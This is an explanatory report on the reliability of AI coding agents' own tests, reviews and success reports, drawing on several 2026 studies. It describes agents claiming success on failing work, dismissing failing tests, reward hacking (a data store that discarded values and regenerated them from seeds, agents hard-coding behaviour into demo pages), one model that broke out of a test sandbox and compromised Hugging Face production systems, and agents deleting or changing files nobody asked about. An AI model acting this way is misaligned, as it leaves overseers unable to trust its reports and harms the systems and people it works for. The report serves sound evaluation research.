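A current coding agent usually has the request as well as the code, and it can run its tests, look at the failures and try again, so one might expect it to do much better. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 73 tasks from real software projects. In each task, an agent built a feature in two to ten stages, with a written specification for every stage. The agents could write and run any tests they liked. The researchers then checked the new behaviour with tests the agents never saw.

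When agents were compared on the same task and stage, their work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time if the agent's final tests had passed and 47.9% of the time if they had failed. So users could learn very little from an agent's report that its tests had passed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the ten agents, the overall rates were almost identical, at 68.6% and 68.1%.

One reason is that agents tended to explain failures away. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it. It checked this in only 23 of them, by running the same test on the code it started with.

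Passing tests were misleading for a different reason. A test can cover a requirement but expect the wrong result. In about two thirds of stages, the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion in the specification, but the work still failed the hidden tests in 45% of those stages. A closer review looked at 60 stages where the agent had covered every criterion and its tests had passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the result that the agent got wrong, so better requirements would have done little to help. In 12 more, the correct result followed from the specifications, and in the remaining 14, it followed from the existing code.

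These numbers cover only the last test run of each stage. If an agent's test finds a fault and the agent repairs it, the stage ends with a pass, so the figures don't measure how much the testing helped along the way. In 18% of the failed stages, the hidden tests didn't compile with the agent's code, often because a function was missing or had the wrong form. This is also a failure to follow the specification, but it is different from misunderstanding what the feature should do.

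Agents also test the wrong part of the program. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined every failed run in an experiment where users add requirements and report problems as they go. In 75.3% of those runs, the agent had either skipped a relevant check of the path a user takes or tested a stand-in for that path. For example, an internal routine for merging data can pass its test while the live service still uses the old behaviour. At the shop, an agent could write a correct new refund function and test it thoroughly without noticing that the refund button on the website still calls the old one.

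The 75.3% covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often successful agents took the same shortcut. Still, it suggests that pressing the button is an easy and useful habit for anyone accepting an agent's work.

### What AI can do with a known correct solution

AI-written tests become much more trustworthy when something independent can check their expected results. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a check to re-examine benchmarks for coding agents. These benchmarks give an agent a written request and accept its solution if it passes a fixed set of tests. They also include a reference solution for the request, which the researchers treat as correct.

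TestJack uses one AI agent to look for violations of the request that the original tests missed. The agent breaks the request into separate requirements, notes which ones the tests cover, and examines the submitted solution for untested code, attempts to cheat and ordinary mistakes. It then writes a test for each suspected violation. A test counts against the solution only if it meets three conditions:

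1. It checks something that the request requires.
2. The known correct solution passes it.
3. The submitted solution fails it.

Suppose the shop had a correct refund program to compare against. An AI suspects that a new program accepts refunds on day 31, so it writes a test that requires a refusal. The correct program refuses and the new one accepts, which confirms the fault. If the AI had wrongly believed that the limit was 28 days, it would have written a test that required a refusal on day 29. The correct program would have failed that test, and TestJack would have discarded it.

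Running tests on the correct program doesn't catch every bad one, though. Suppose the AI writes a test that requires the refusal message to read "Too late", and the correct program happens to use those words. The test passes, even though none of the three rules specifies the wording. TestJack therefore has a second AI agent judge each test against the request alone and reject any that require something the request doesn't.

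TestJack caught one solution to a task that required compressed data to be smaller than a baseline. The agent had cut off the end of the data. The result was shorter, which was all the original test checked, but it was no longer a valid compressed file. A test that tries to decompress the data detects this.

Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 solutions that had passed their benchmarks' own tests, and refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%.

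| Benchmark | Solutions that had passed | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

The agents' success rate across all attempts, including those that had already failed, fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. DeepSWE dominates the total, but TestJack still refuted 18.6% on the other four benchmarks together. DeepSWE's high refutation rate is striking because its makers wrote its tests by hand to avoid the weak tests of earlier benchmarks.

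The AI needed to see actual solutions to find most of the violations. On the three benchmarks used for this comparison, when it strengthened a task's tests without seeing any solution, it found only 13.4% of the violations that the full audit found. People who write tests have the same trouble, since it is hard to foresee that somebody will, for example, cut the end off a file.

The weakest point is the first condition, because an AI decides what the request requires. A cheaper version of TestJack shows how much depends on that judgment. It audits a sample of solutions and reuses the resulting tests on all the others for the same task. The cheaper version found 72.4% of the full audit's refutations at 15.4% of the cost, but the full audit agreed with only about half of the cheaper version's refutations. The researchers attributed the disagreement mainly to vague requests. In one task, for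 example, the correct solution could handle a colon in a file name, but the request didn't make clear whether this was required.

### Where the first oracle comes from

TestJack could rely on solutions that developers had merged into real projects or that the benchmarks' makers had supplied. A shop that orders a new refund program has no such solution to check it against. So AI can extend a trusted oracle to thousands of cases, but somebody has to find that oracle first.

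A team can take the expected results from an old program if it is willing to keep that program's mistakes. For leap years and tax rates, it can use a public standard. It can also have AI write several versions of the program and take the answer most of them give. Mughal and Bilal rank this below comparison with an independently developed program, because versions from one model are likely to share its errors of interpretation.

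The owner's answer is the only basis for deciding when the 30 days begin. Once the owner says "from delivery", an AI can write tests for late parcels, time zones and leap days without asking again. But it will need another answer if an order arrives in two parcels a week apart.

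## Can one AI system reliably approve another's work?

When an AI system reports a crash, it can supply the request that causes it, and anyone can send that request to confirm the crash. An approval comes with no such evidence. If a second agent reads the refund program and answers "correct", the shop can't rerun anything to confirm that the program has no faults. Approvals would still be very useful if they were usually right, because coding agents write changes faster than people can read them.

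### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when nobody checks an agent's work before asking for more. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, divides the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. Each request has a written specification and hidden tests taken from the project's developers. After the agent changes the code and submits it, the next request starts in a fresh conversation, with the code as the agent left it. Nobody tells the agent whether its work passed.

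Ten agents completed 51% of the chains on average, meaning that the code passed every hidden test after the twentieth request. The researchers contrast this with 95% for single requests. That figure appears to come from a separate setting, where the agent starts from the developers' own code, which is known to pass its tests. Inside the chains, the agents completed only 66–84% of requests. Most of this difference comes from failures left over from earlier requests. Only 8.6% of requests in the chains led to a new failure, but in another 18.3% the code still had an older one, and the 66–84% figure seems to count those as incomplete too.

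The fall from 95% to 51% is no larger than multiplication alone predicts. If an agent gets each request right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets twenty in a row right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The agents got through 39% of chains without missing or breaking anything, and reached 51% by repairing some failures later.

There is better evidence that unnoticed mistakes do harm. For three models, Cuadron and Gupta took the requests that came right after a missed mistake and compared how the same model did on the agent's broken code and on the developers' correct code. The requests failed 22–29% of the time on the broken code and 6–14% on the correct code. The difference was clear for two of the models and uncertain for the third, Claude Fable 5. Who had written the code mattered much less. When an agent's earlier work had passed the hidden tests, later requests succeeded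 almost as often on it as on the developers' code.

In 44% of the chains that went wrong, the first failure was in something that had worked before, usually something the agent itself had added. In one chain, request 8 was for three labels that a programmer can attach to a function to turn it into a command. GPT-5.6 built them correctly. Request 9 was to make the three work together on one function. Working in a new conversation, the agent looked for older behaviour to preserve, concluded that there was none, and rewrote two of the labels so that they no longer worked on their own. All 41 application tests it could see passed.

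AI judges examined the 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 of them to the hidden tests rather than to the agent, because those tests required more than the specification or conflicted with it.

### How well the models reviewed each other

Cuadron and Gupta then had the ten models review code. For each model, they collected 109 wrong implementations and paired each one with a correct implementation the model had written for the same request. Every model reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written each one. It could write and run tests before accepting the code, rejecting it or abstaining.

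A reviewer that rejects everything catches every fault, so the share of faults caught means little by itself. Youden's *J* also takes the correct code into account:

*J* = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 wrong and 100 correct versions of the refund program. It rejects 60 of the wrong ones and accepts 80 of the correct ones, so *J* = 0.60 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.40. A perfect reviewer scores 1, while one that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 0.

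| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

Seven of the ten models were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct code, but they still accepted 40–55% of the wrong code.

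Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are wrong. At these rates, Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, would approve about 7.7 of the 10 wrong changes and 83 of the 90 correct ones. So 8.5% of the changes it approved would be wrong, compared with 10% without review. GPT-6 Astra would reject more than half of the correct changes, and 9.7% of the changes it approved would be wrong.

This was a hard test because every wrong implementation had already got past an agent that almost certainly ran tests before submitting it. Some probably did what the request asked but broke something an earlier request had required, and a reviewer may not have known about that requirement.

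AI reviewers have done far better on other code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, although the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. *J* was therefore above 0.37 for each of those eleven. A team can't assume that an AI reviewer is either useless or reliable, and should test it on some of the team's own code whose faults are already known. The test should include correct code, since rejecting good work was a problem in both experiments.

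### What one message from outside recovered

The agents did better when something outside them reported their failures. In another run of BOBA-Bench, an agent whose work failed a hidden test got a message that verification had failed, but not which test, and had one chance to repair the code before the next request. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. But the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked also rose, by 3–9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the agent starting each repair without the conversation in which it wrote the code.

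Detailed feedback helped more than repeated feedback. In a version that kept each agent in one long conversation, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their mistakes after one message without details, and about 46% when the message named the failing tests. Repeating the message without details took about three rounds to reach the same rate. A shop owner who writes "it refused a parcel that arrived yesterday" tells the agent much more than one who writes "wrong".

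An AI reviewer could send such messages too, but some would be false alarms. In tests with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, randomly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain. The strict reviewers rejected 41–58% of correct code, so their messages would be close to useless even without counting the faults they missed.

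A person trying out the program would be less thorough than the hidden tests, but could notice a problem that no test covers. BOBA-Bench can't measure this advantage because it defines correct as passing the developers' tests.

### Concerns that people raised and AI did not

Much of what people review has no hidden test. For example, many projects now contain plain-language instruction files, with names such as AGENTS.md, that tell coding agents which commands to run and which conventions to follow. A test can't show whether a rule in such a file is necessary.

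In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to instruction files, after checking that the concerns were well founded. They then gave three AI reviewers the same changes, along with the rest of each project's files.

| AI reviewer | Model | Human concerns it also raised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75 (3.9%) |
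| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (3.2%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 (1.3%) |
| All three combined | | 132 (6.9%) |

The AI reviewers were especially bad at judging whether a rule should exist. People had objected 146 times that a rule was trivial or of little value, and the three AI reviewers together matched one of those objections. They matched none of the 38 complaints about files, commands or practices that had never existed. In one case, a file mentioned a folder that didn't exist, and OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure.

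A coding agent loads a project's instruction file as its own instructions, so in several cases the reviewer followed the rules it was supposed to judge.

The study favours people because it counts only the concerns that people raised. An AI reviewer got no credit for a valid concern that the human reviewers missed, so the study can't show who reviewed better overall. It also doesn't show how many of one person's concerns a second person would have raised, and that number might be low too. The researchers turned off web access and trimmed the projects' histories to keep the answers from leaking, which removed background that the human reviewers could use. All three models have since had stronger successors.

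Even so, a general inability to review doesn't explain the result. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark on ordinary code in which single AI tools identified 20–32% of the expected findings. Instruction files seem unusually difficult because judging them depends on knowing what the project's members want from their agents.

### What developers do with AI reviews

Field studies show how developers respond to AI reviews in their own projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. The study counted a suggestion as adopted if a later change moved the same line closer to the suggested code and the project kept that change.

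In these projects, AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and human reviewers made 25,673. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones, or about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. They did not adopt the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions.

A low adoption rate suggests that AI reviewers are poor at judging what is worth raising, much as they were poor at judging the severity of faults in curl. The suggestions developers didn't adopt may still have been correct, since a developer can skip a correct suggestion that isn't worth the trouble.

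*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of pull requests that only AI had commented on, and 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. The paper attributes part of the gap to noise, because in 60% of the abandoned pull requests with only AI comments, at most 30% of the comments concerned a serious issue. However, it didn't make the same count for the merged ones. The causation could also be reversed, since maintainers may not bother to review a pull request they don't want.

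Neither study tests AI approval directly. In the pull requests that Chowdhury and colleagues examined, AI reviewers working alone only left comments and did not decide whether to merge.

### Why adding reviewers may not help

When a team adds more AI reviewers because one is unreliable, the extra reviewers can narrow the evaluation gap by catching violations of the rules, but they bring no new evidence of what the owner wants or how the real payment service behaves. Krentsel and colleagues argue that reviewers with the same requirements and background information judge the program against the same premises. For example, if ten agents get the shop's three written rules and check whether the program may refund $2,400 within a second, all ten should approve, because the rules allow it.

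Models may also overlook the same faults because of how developers trained them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and a reviewer from one model family share their design, training data and reward signal, so their errors aren't independent. This makes a large difference to the arithmetic. If each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of the faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

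*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults (*m* = 20%) and their misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), 4% of faults get past both. If their misses are correlated at *ρ* = 0.5, 12% get past both. At *ρ* = 1, they miss the same faults, so the second reviewer adds nothing and 20% still get through.

There is fair evidence that models' errors are correlated, but not of how strongly they are correlated in code review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. In BOBA-Bench, when two models both failed in a chain of requests, they first failed on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if the positions of their first failures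 had been independent. Part of this overlap is because some requests were harder than others.

In a small example from the instruction-file study, Codex and Claude Code separately told an author to replace Java 21 with Java 25 as the latest long-term support version. A human reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was right at the time. Because two AI reviewers agreed, a busy author might well have made the change.

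Models were also more lenient towards their own code. In the BOBA-Bench reviews, the three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but 37–52% of other models', even though the researchers had removed the names of the models that wrote them. They also rejected less of their own correct code, so they seem to have been more lenient towards their own work in general, not just worse at spotting particular faults in it. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed an agent's code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work. Some developers forbid an agent to certify its own work for this reason.

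### Making the reviewers less alike

The usual reply is to use different models, start each review in a fresh conversation, let the reviewers run the code, and accept a change only if every reviewer approves it. Some developers expect arrangements like this to make human review unnecessary.

Using different models turns up more problems. The three reviewers of instruction files together found 6.9% of the human concerns, while the best single reviewer found 3.9%. Only three concerns were found by every reviewer. In the benchmark on ordinary code, four tools together reached 41.5%. Repeating a review with the same model can also help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, pairs of reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their combined findings. But these figures count findings, and a group of reviewers that finds more real problems may also raise more false alarms.

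The AI reviewers in BOBA-Bench worked in fresh conversations and could run the code, but that wasn't enough to make their approval reliable. They ran tests that exercised the code in 94–98% of reviews, and the results of those reviews were within two points of the overall results. Running a test doesn't help much if the reviewer has misunderstood what the result should be. A reviewer's tests passed the correct implementation and failed the incorrect one paired with it in only 2–13% of cases.

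Requiring two systems to agree before approving code lets through less wrong code but rejects more correct code. If the errors of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 were independent, which is a generous assumption, together they would let through 0.770 × 0.549, or about 42%, of the wrong code, a big improvement on 77%. But they would let through only about 54% of the correct code. Their joint *J* would be 0.12, slightly worse than that of Opus 5.5 alone.

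Adding an independent reference is more promising than adding another opinion. TestJack's agents could discard many of their mistaken suspicions because they could test them against a known correct solution. A shop with only one version of its refund program can still give the reviewer something the coding agent didn't have, such as a list of past complaints or the owner's answers about difficult cases.

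### Can an agent's report on its own work be trusted?

An accurate report from the agent that wrote the code would save reviewers a lot of work. Cuadron and Gupta compared 300 incorrect submissions from five models with 300 correct ones. The agent's closing message claimed success in 79% of the incorrect submissions and 70% of the correct ones, so the claim was no sign that the work was correct. In at least 14% of the incorrect submissions, the agent's own test output had named a test that the submission later failed in hidden grading, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it. In those cases, a reviewer could have learned more from the raw test output than from the agent's summary.

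Even an accurate report can mislead. In one BOBA-Bench chain, Claude Fable 5 had to add a single method to a library. After adding it, the model noticed that two older tests were failing and changed another part of the library until they passed. It then reported that all 87 tests passed, but the two tests were out of date, and the change broke behaviour required by earlier requests. The shop owner could be misled in a similar way if the agent can't find the file of past refunds and tests the program on invented ones. "All tests pass" would be true, but the owner would probably assume the tests used real refunds.

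Agents also cheat on the task itself, and how often they do varies greatly by model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates from 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates come from chosen scenarios and may not match everyday work, but a team that trusts one model's reports should still check again before switching to another, even one from the same company.

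## How do requirements that nobody wrote down get broken?

The shop's owner never wrote that a person should look at a $2,400 refund before the money goes out. That rule is an unexpressed requirement, something a stakeholder would insist on but has not stated. A program can break such a rule and still pass every check, even the AI audits by Yao and colleagues, which compare a solution only with what the request requires.

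### Why people leave requirements unsaid

Krentsel and colleagues trace the requirement gap to omission, ambiguity, conflict and change. People omit requirements for different reasons. Some seem too obvious to mention, some are hard to put into words, and some occur to people only when they see the result.

| Kind | Why the rules don't settle it | In the refund program |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | Nobody thinks it needs saying | The money goes to the customer who paid, not to whoever filled in the form |
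| Tacit | People can apply it but can't state it as a rule | The employee who used to handle refunds could tell when a story didn't add up |
| Ambiguous | The words seem clear to the person who wrote them | "Refund the amount paid" may or may not include the delivery charge |
| Conflicting | Nobody noticed that two wishes collide | The owner wants refunds to go out within a minute, but only after the stockroom has checked the returned item |
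| Discovered | The wish forms when someone sees the result | The owner watches $2,400 leave the account and wants a person to approve every four-figure refund |

These kinds of unwritten requirement differ in how easily people can put them into words. If somebody asks whether the money should go to the person who paid, the owner can answer at once. But the employee who is good at spotting false claims may have to go through dozens of requests before anyone can work out what makes a story suspicious.

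AI agents can break even obvious requirements if nobody writes them down. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build data stores from short specifications, one of which set a memory budget of 8 GB. The first workable program used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of testing. The person who wrote the specification had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some memory free. The researchers added a line about headroom, and the same agent then left about 15% free.

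### The data store that didn't keep the data

Another case from the same project involves key-value stores, which are databases that save a value under a key (say, an address under a customer number) and return it on request. In the researchers' system, Jitskit, AI agents design a store, write it, measure its speed and use the results to try again. The goal is a store that handles as many requests per second as possible while passing the correctness tests.

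1. The speed test came from YCSB, a standard benchmark. It filled the store with made-up values, each calculated from its key and a seed, a small starting number for a random-number generator.
2. For about twelve rounds, the agents made no progress.
3. Then an agent noticed how the benchmark produced its values. It wrote a store that kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and threw the value away.
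4. When the test asked for a value, the store recalculated it from the seed. The bytes were right, so the correctness tests passed.
5. Everything now fitted in memory, and the reported speed rose about sixfold.
6. A human reviewer, surprised by the jump, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that was supposed to read stored data.

A sample specification in the paper calls for 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, with a memory budget of 8 GB. Storing seeds instead would take 4 GB. But nobody can calculate a real customer's address from a customer number, so the store would have been useless with real data.

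This is reward hacking, and it required no intent to deceive. The process kept whatever scored best, which was throwing the data away. Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom worked on the store, admit they had not thought to specify that a store must store what its clients give it.

They count the case as both a requirement gap and a model gap, because the test values were also unrealistically predictable. The requirement gap is debatable, because the sample specification requires a read to return the last value written, and a store can do that for arbitrary values only if it keeps them. On that reading, the requirement was already in the specification and the fault was in the test data.

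### Which repair narrows which gap

| Repair | What it narrows | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write down that the store must keep any value a client supplies | Requirement gap | The seed trick still passes, because the test values are still predictable |
| Test with unpredictable values | Model gap | The trick fails, but a store that loses everything in a restart may pass if nobody wrote that data must survive one |
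| Prove that the store meets the old requirements for the old test values | Evaluation gap | The proof can succeed for a store that keeps only seeds |
| Release to a few users and compare what they read with what they wrote | Can reveal either of the outer gaps | Those users may lose data first |

Unpredictable values would have been enough to stop this trick, but the written requirement would not. Writing the requirement down still helps, because whoever builds the next test will know what to look for. The trick came back when Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code without Jitskit's safeguards on data from a Tencent photo service. Claude Code stored only a prefix for each key and recalculated the value when it was requested.

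Sometimes only the stakeholder can say whether a shortcut is a hack. In another run, the keys in the test were closely packed whole numbers, so the agent used each key directly as a position in a list and skipped the usual lookup. With names or scattered numbers as keys, the store would have silently returned wrong data. But if the real keys will always be closely packed whole numbers, the shortcut is a good optimisation, and the researchers advise stating that fact about the keys in the specification.

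### Can people close the gap by writing more down?

After each surprise, the owner can add a rule, and it might seem that the list will one day be complete. Krentsel and colleagues argue that, for software in an open and changing world, nobody could ever certify that it was. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The requirement gap is closed only if the requirements permit exactly the behaviour that stakeholders would accept, in every situation that matters.
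2. People can't put everything they want into words.
3. People discover some of what they want only when they see what the program does.
4. Nobody can list every situation that matters.
5. So nobody can show, by writing more down, that the gap is closed.

**People can't put everything into words.** This idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. But people could state some of what they haven't stated if somebody showed them the right case. After twenty false claims, the shop's employee may realise that the photo of the damage was always missing. Computers can now recognise faces too, by learning from examples without anyone writing down the rules. The premise is enough for the argument because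 it limits what people can achieve by writing, but it doesn't show that software can never follow tacit knowledge. Whether an AI trained on the owner's past decisions could stand in for the owner is a separate question.

**People discover what they want by seeing the result.** Frederick Brooks, who had managed a huge software project at IBM, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1987) that the hardest part of building software is deciding precisely what to build. He recommended prototypes because clients can't specify everything before they have tried a version of the software. This seems most true of new software. It is less true of old, stable work, because a shop that has handled refunds for thirty years has already run into most of the unexpected cases.

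**Nobody can list every situation.** John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called a version of this the qualification problem. To state when a rowing boat will get someone across a river, one would have to add that it has oars, that it doesn't leak, that nobody has chained it to the dock, and so on without end. A general rule such as "Never refund more than the customer paid" can cover situations that nobody has imagined. Rules like this leave far fewer situations uncovered, but they also have exceptions. For example, an owner who decides to cover return postage on faulty goods will need to refund more than the customer paid.

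The conclusion is sound, but it concerns only certification. The gap may be small, or even closed, without anyone being able to prove it. Business contracts are in the same position. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), studied contracts that can't provide for every contingency. Companies sign such contracts every day, and they manage because somebody can renegotiate or rule on a case that the contract doesn't cover.

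People can write down every requirement for a bounded problem. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the formula (*x* + *y*) mod 256 gives the right output for all of them. If people only want correct sums, that formula covers everything they need. If they also care about speed, power use or heat, they have to add more requirements.

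### Why AI may raise the risk

AI agents can try far more designs against a fixed check than people can. Suppose one in 200 candidate designs exploits a hole in the tests. A programmer who tries three designs has about a 1.5% chance of finding one. An agent that tries 500 has about a 92% chance, and it will keep the exploit if that scores best. The real odds may be worse, because the agent also learns more about what the tests reward each time it fails one.

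*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three forms of reward hacking in software: exploiting the tests, manipulating the environment in which they run, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. The seed trick exploited the tests. A much more serious case from July 2026 involved the environment. Krentsel and colleagues report that an OpenAI model working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of its isolated test system, reached the internet and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the benchmark's solutions. The task rewarded having the solutions, and nobody had stated that the model must work them out inside the test system.

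*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports a similar tendency in leading models, which tend to obtain the answers to hard programming tasks instead of working them out. Training may contribute to this. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the check in 0.6% of cases, while a related model with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers only one model family and one benchmark.

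A high score can also mislead without any cheating. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents to do a recurring job. Those that scored 90 or above by the end of development averaged 9.9 on cases held back from the builder. That drop could come from deliberate cheating, but it could equally come from fitting the program too closely to the visible cases.

Agents may also lack local knowledge. Someone who has worked at the shop for years knows that customers return Christmas presents in January, while an agent knows only what it can read. But missing knowledge can't account for the seed trick. Any current model can explain what a data store is for, so the agent had the relevant common sense but didn't apply it.

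### What agents leave out

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive table as a reusable library, a package of parts that programmers can use in their own websites. The agents had a working version in another framework to copy, so the intended behaviour was clear. The researchers checked 222 behaviours with hidden tests. These tests ran on a demonstration page because a library does nothing visible by itself.

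In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. In the other twelve runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not see the test code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests, and in the twelfth the agent never ran them. But in seven of the twelve, the agent built some of the table's behaviour directly into the demonstration page, leaving that part of the library unused or missing. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

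The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run, they switched off the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a run with a working library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

The task explicitly asked for reusable parts, but the tests didn't check for them. An unwritten requirement is missing from the task too, so an agent has even less reason to meet it. Ma and colleagues don't call the behaviour reward hacking, because a correct library would pass every test. The study's 18 runs on one task show that this can happen, but not how often. It happened in five of six runs with GPT-5.5 and two of six with Claude Opus 4.7.

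Old programs contain many requirements that are recorded only in the code. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) examines what happens to these requirements when an agent rewrites the program. The program in the study manages shopping malls and has been in use for over two decades. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, rewrote 12 of its features in a modern language in a single pass without human feedback. One of the researchers, who maintains the program, had catalogued 160 rules and 171 database operations in the old code.

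The new code preserved 70% of these 331 items, with 92% preserved in the simplest features and 47% in the most complex. Of the 100 failures, the agent had built 6 incorrectly and left out the other 94.

Some of the lost rules had never looked like rules. For example, the old program loaded only brands with a number above zero, which kept invalid records out of a list. Another loss was similar to the sofa refund. When a purchase request needed approval, the old program emailed the approvers and kept the request pending until they acted, but the new program saved the request as open and emailed nobody.

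Alves and colleagues conclude that the agent favoured explicit rules over implicit ones, but they support this with examples rather than separate counts for each kind. The agent could read all the code that contained the rules. Rules may have been lost as much because they were scattered through the code as because they were implicit. The agent preserved 92–95% of the rules in three medium-complexity features whose rules were in a few well-organised places, and half of them in a fourth whose rules were spread across many files.

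### What agents do without being asked

Someone who asks for one function usually assumes that the rest of the project will stay the same. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 7,400 routine tasks to test whether agents respect such unstated limits. The paper covers ten combinations of agent and model, all with models from 2025.

| Unrequested side effect | Kind of task | Highest rate | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 |
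|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the description of the function | Completing a function | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| Changed unrelated files | Moving or deleting code and files | 21.5% | 8.0% |
| Deleted files that should have stayed | Moving or deleting code and files | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Left behind extra files | Running or testing code | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Changed the system unnecessarily, such as by installing packages | Running or testing code | 53.0% | 28.0% |

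Many of the extra files were test scripts and drafts, which are mostly a nuisance, but a deleted file can be much worse. An AI judged the changes to the system and agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of a sample.

Writing down more rules helped little. When Do and colleagues added general rules to the instructions, such as inspecting related files before making a change, the average rate across all eleven kinds of misbehaviour went from 12.8% to 13.0% with one agent and from 18.2% to 17.0% with another. When they instead gave the agents only the rules and special tools relevant to each task, the rates fell to 6.1% and 12.3%. One of these tools can edit only a single function, which protects the rest of the file even if nobody wrote a rule about it.

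### Would a human programmer have known better?

Models are trained on writing about shops, databases and fraud, so an agent may add a sensible safeguard that neither the owner nor a programmer would have thought of. In the SWE-Misbehavior tests, agents almost always preserved a function's signature (the name and inputs that other code relies on). Krentsel and colleagues expect stronger agents to resolve common, well-documented omissions by themselves. The remaining omissions would involve rare situations and facts about a particular organisation, such as whether a deleted file should stay deleted after the company restores a backup.

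*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) measured this kind of common sense with 205 simulated phone-assistant tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, and the agent should know without being told to spare active projects and files with no backup. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the criteria in 48.3% of tasks, though newer models have appeared since. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the results don't show how often agents fail everyday requests.

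People also miss requirements that nobody wrote down, as the key-value store's own designers did. Ma, Alves, Do and their colleagues didn't give the same tasks to human programmers, so their studies can't show that people would have done better. That probably depends on the person. A programmer with ten years at the shop has knowledge that no agent can look up, but a contractor on their first day may know less than an agent that has read all the old complaints.

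A person caught the seed trick, but only because a sixfold gain looked suspicious. A trick that gained 5% might have gone unnoticed. Jitskit also has an AI auditor, which later caught several other shortcuts and added tests against them. The researchers still found more omissions when they compared the finished stores with what real use requires. No store reclaimed space from old data, because a 30-second test never filled one up. One store's code discarded new data in an unusual case, next to a comment that this "should be extremely rare".

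### When the requirement was there all along

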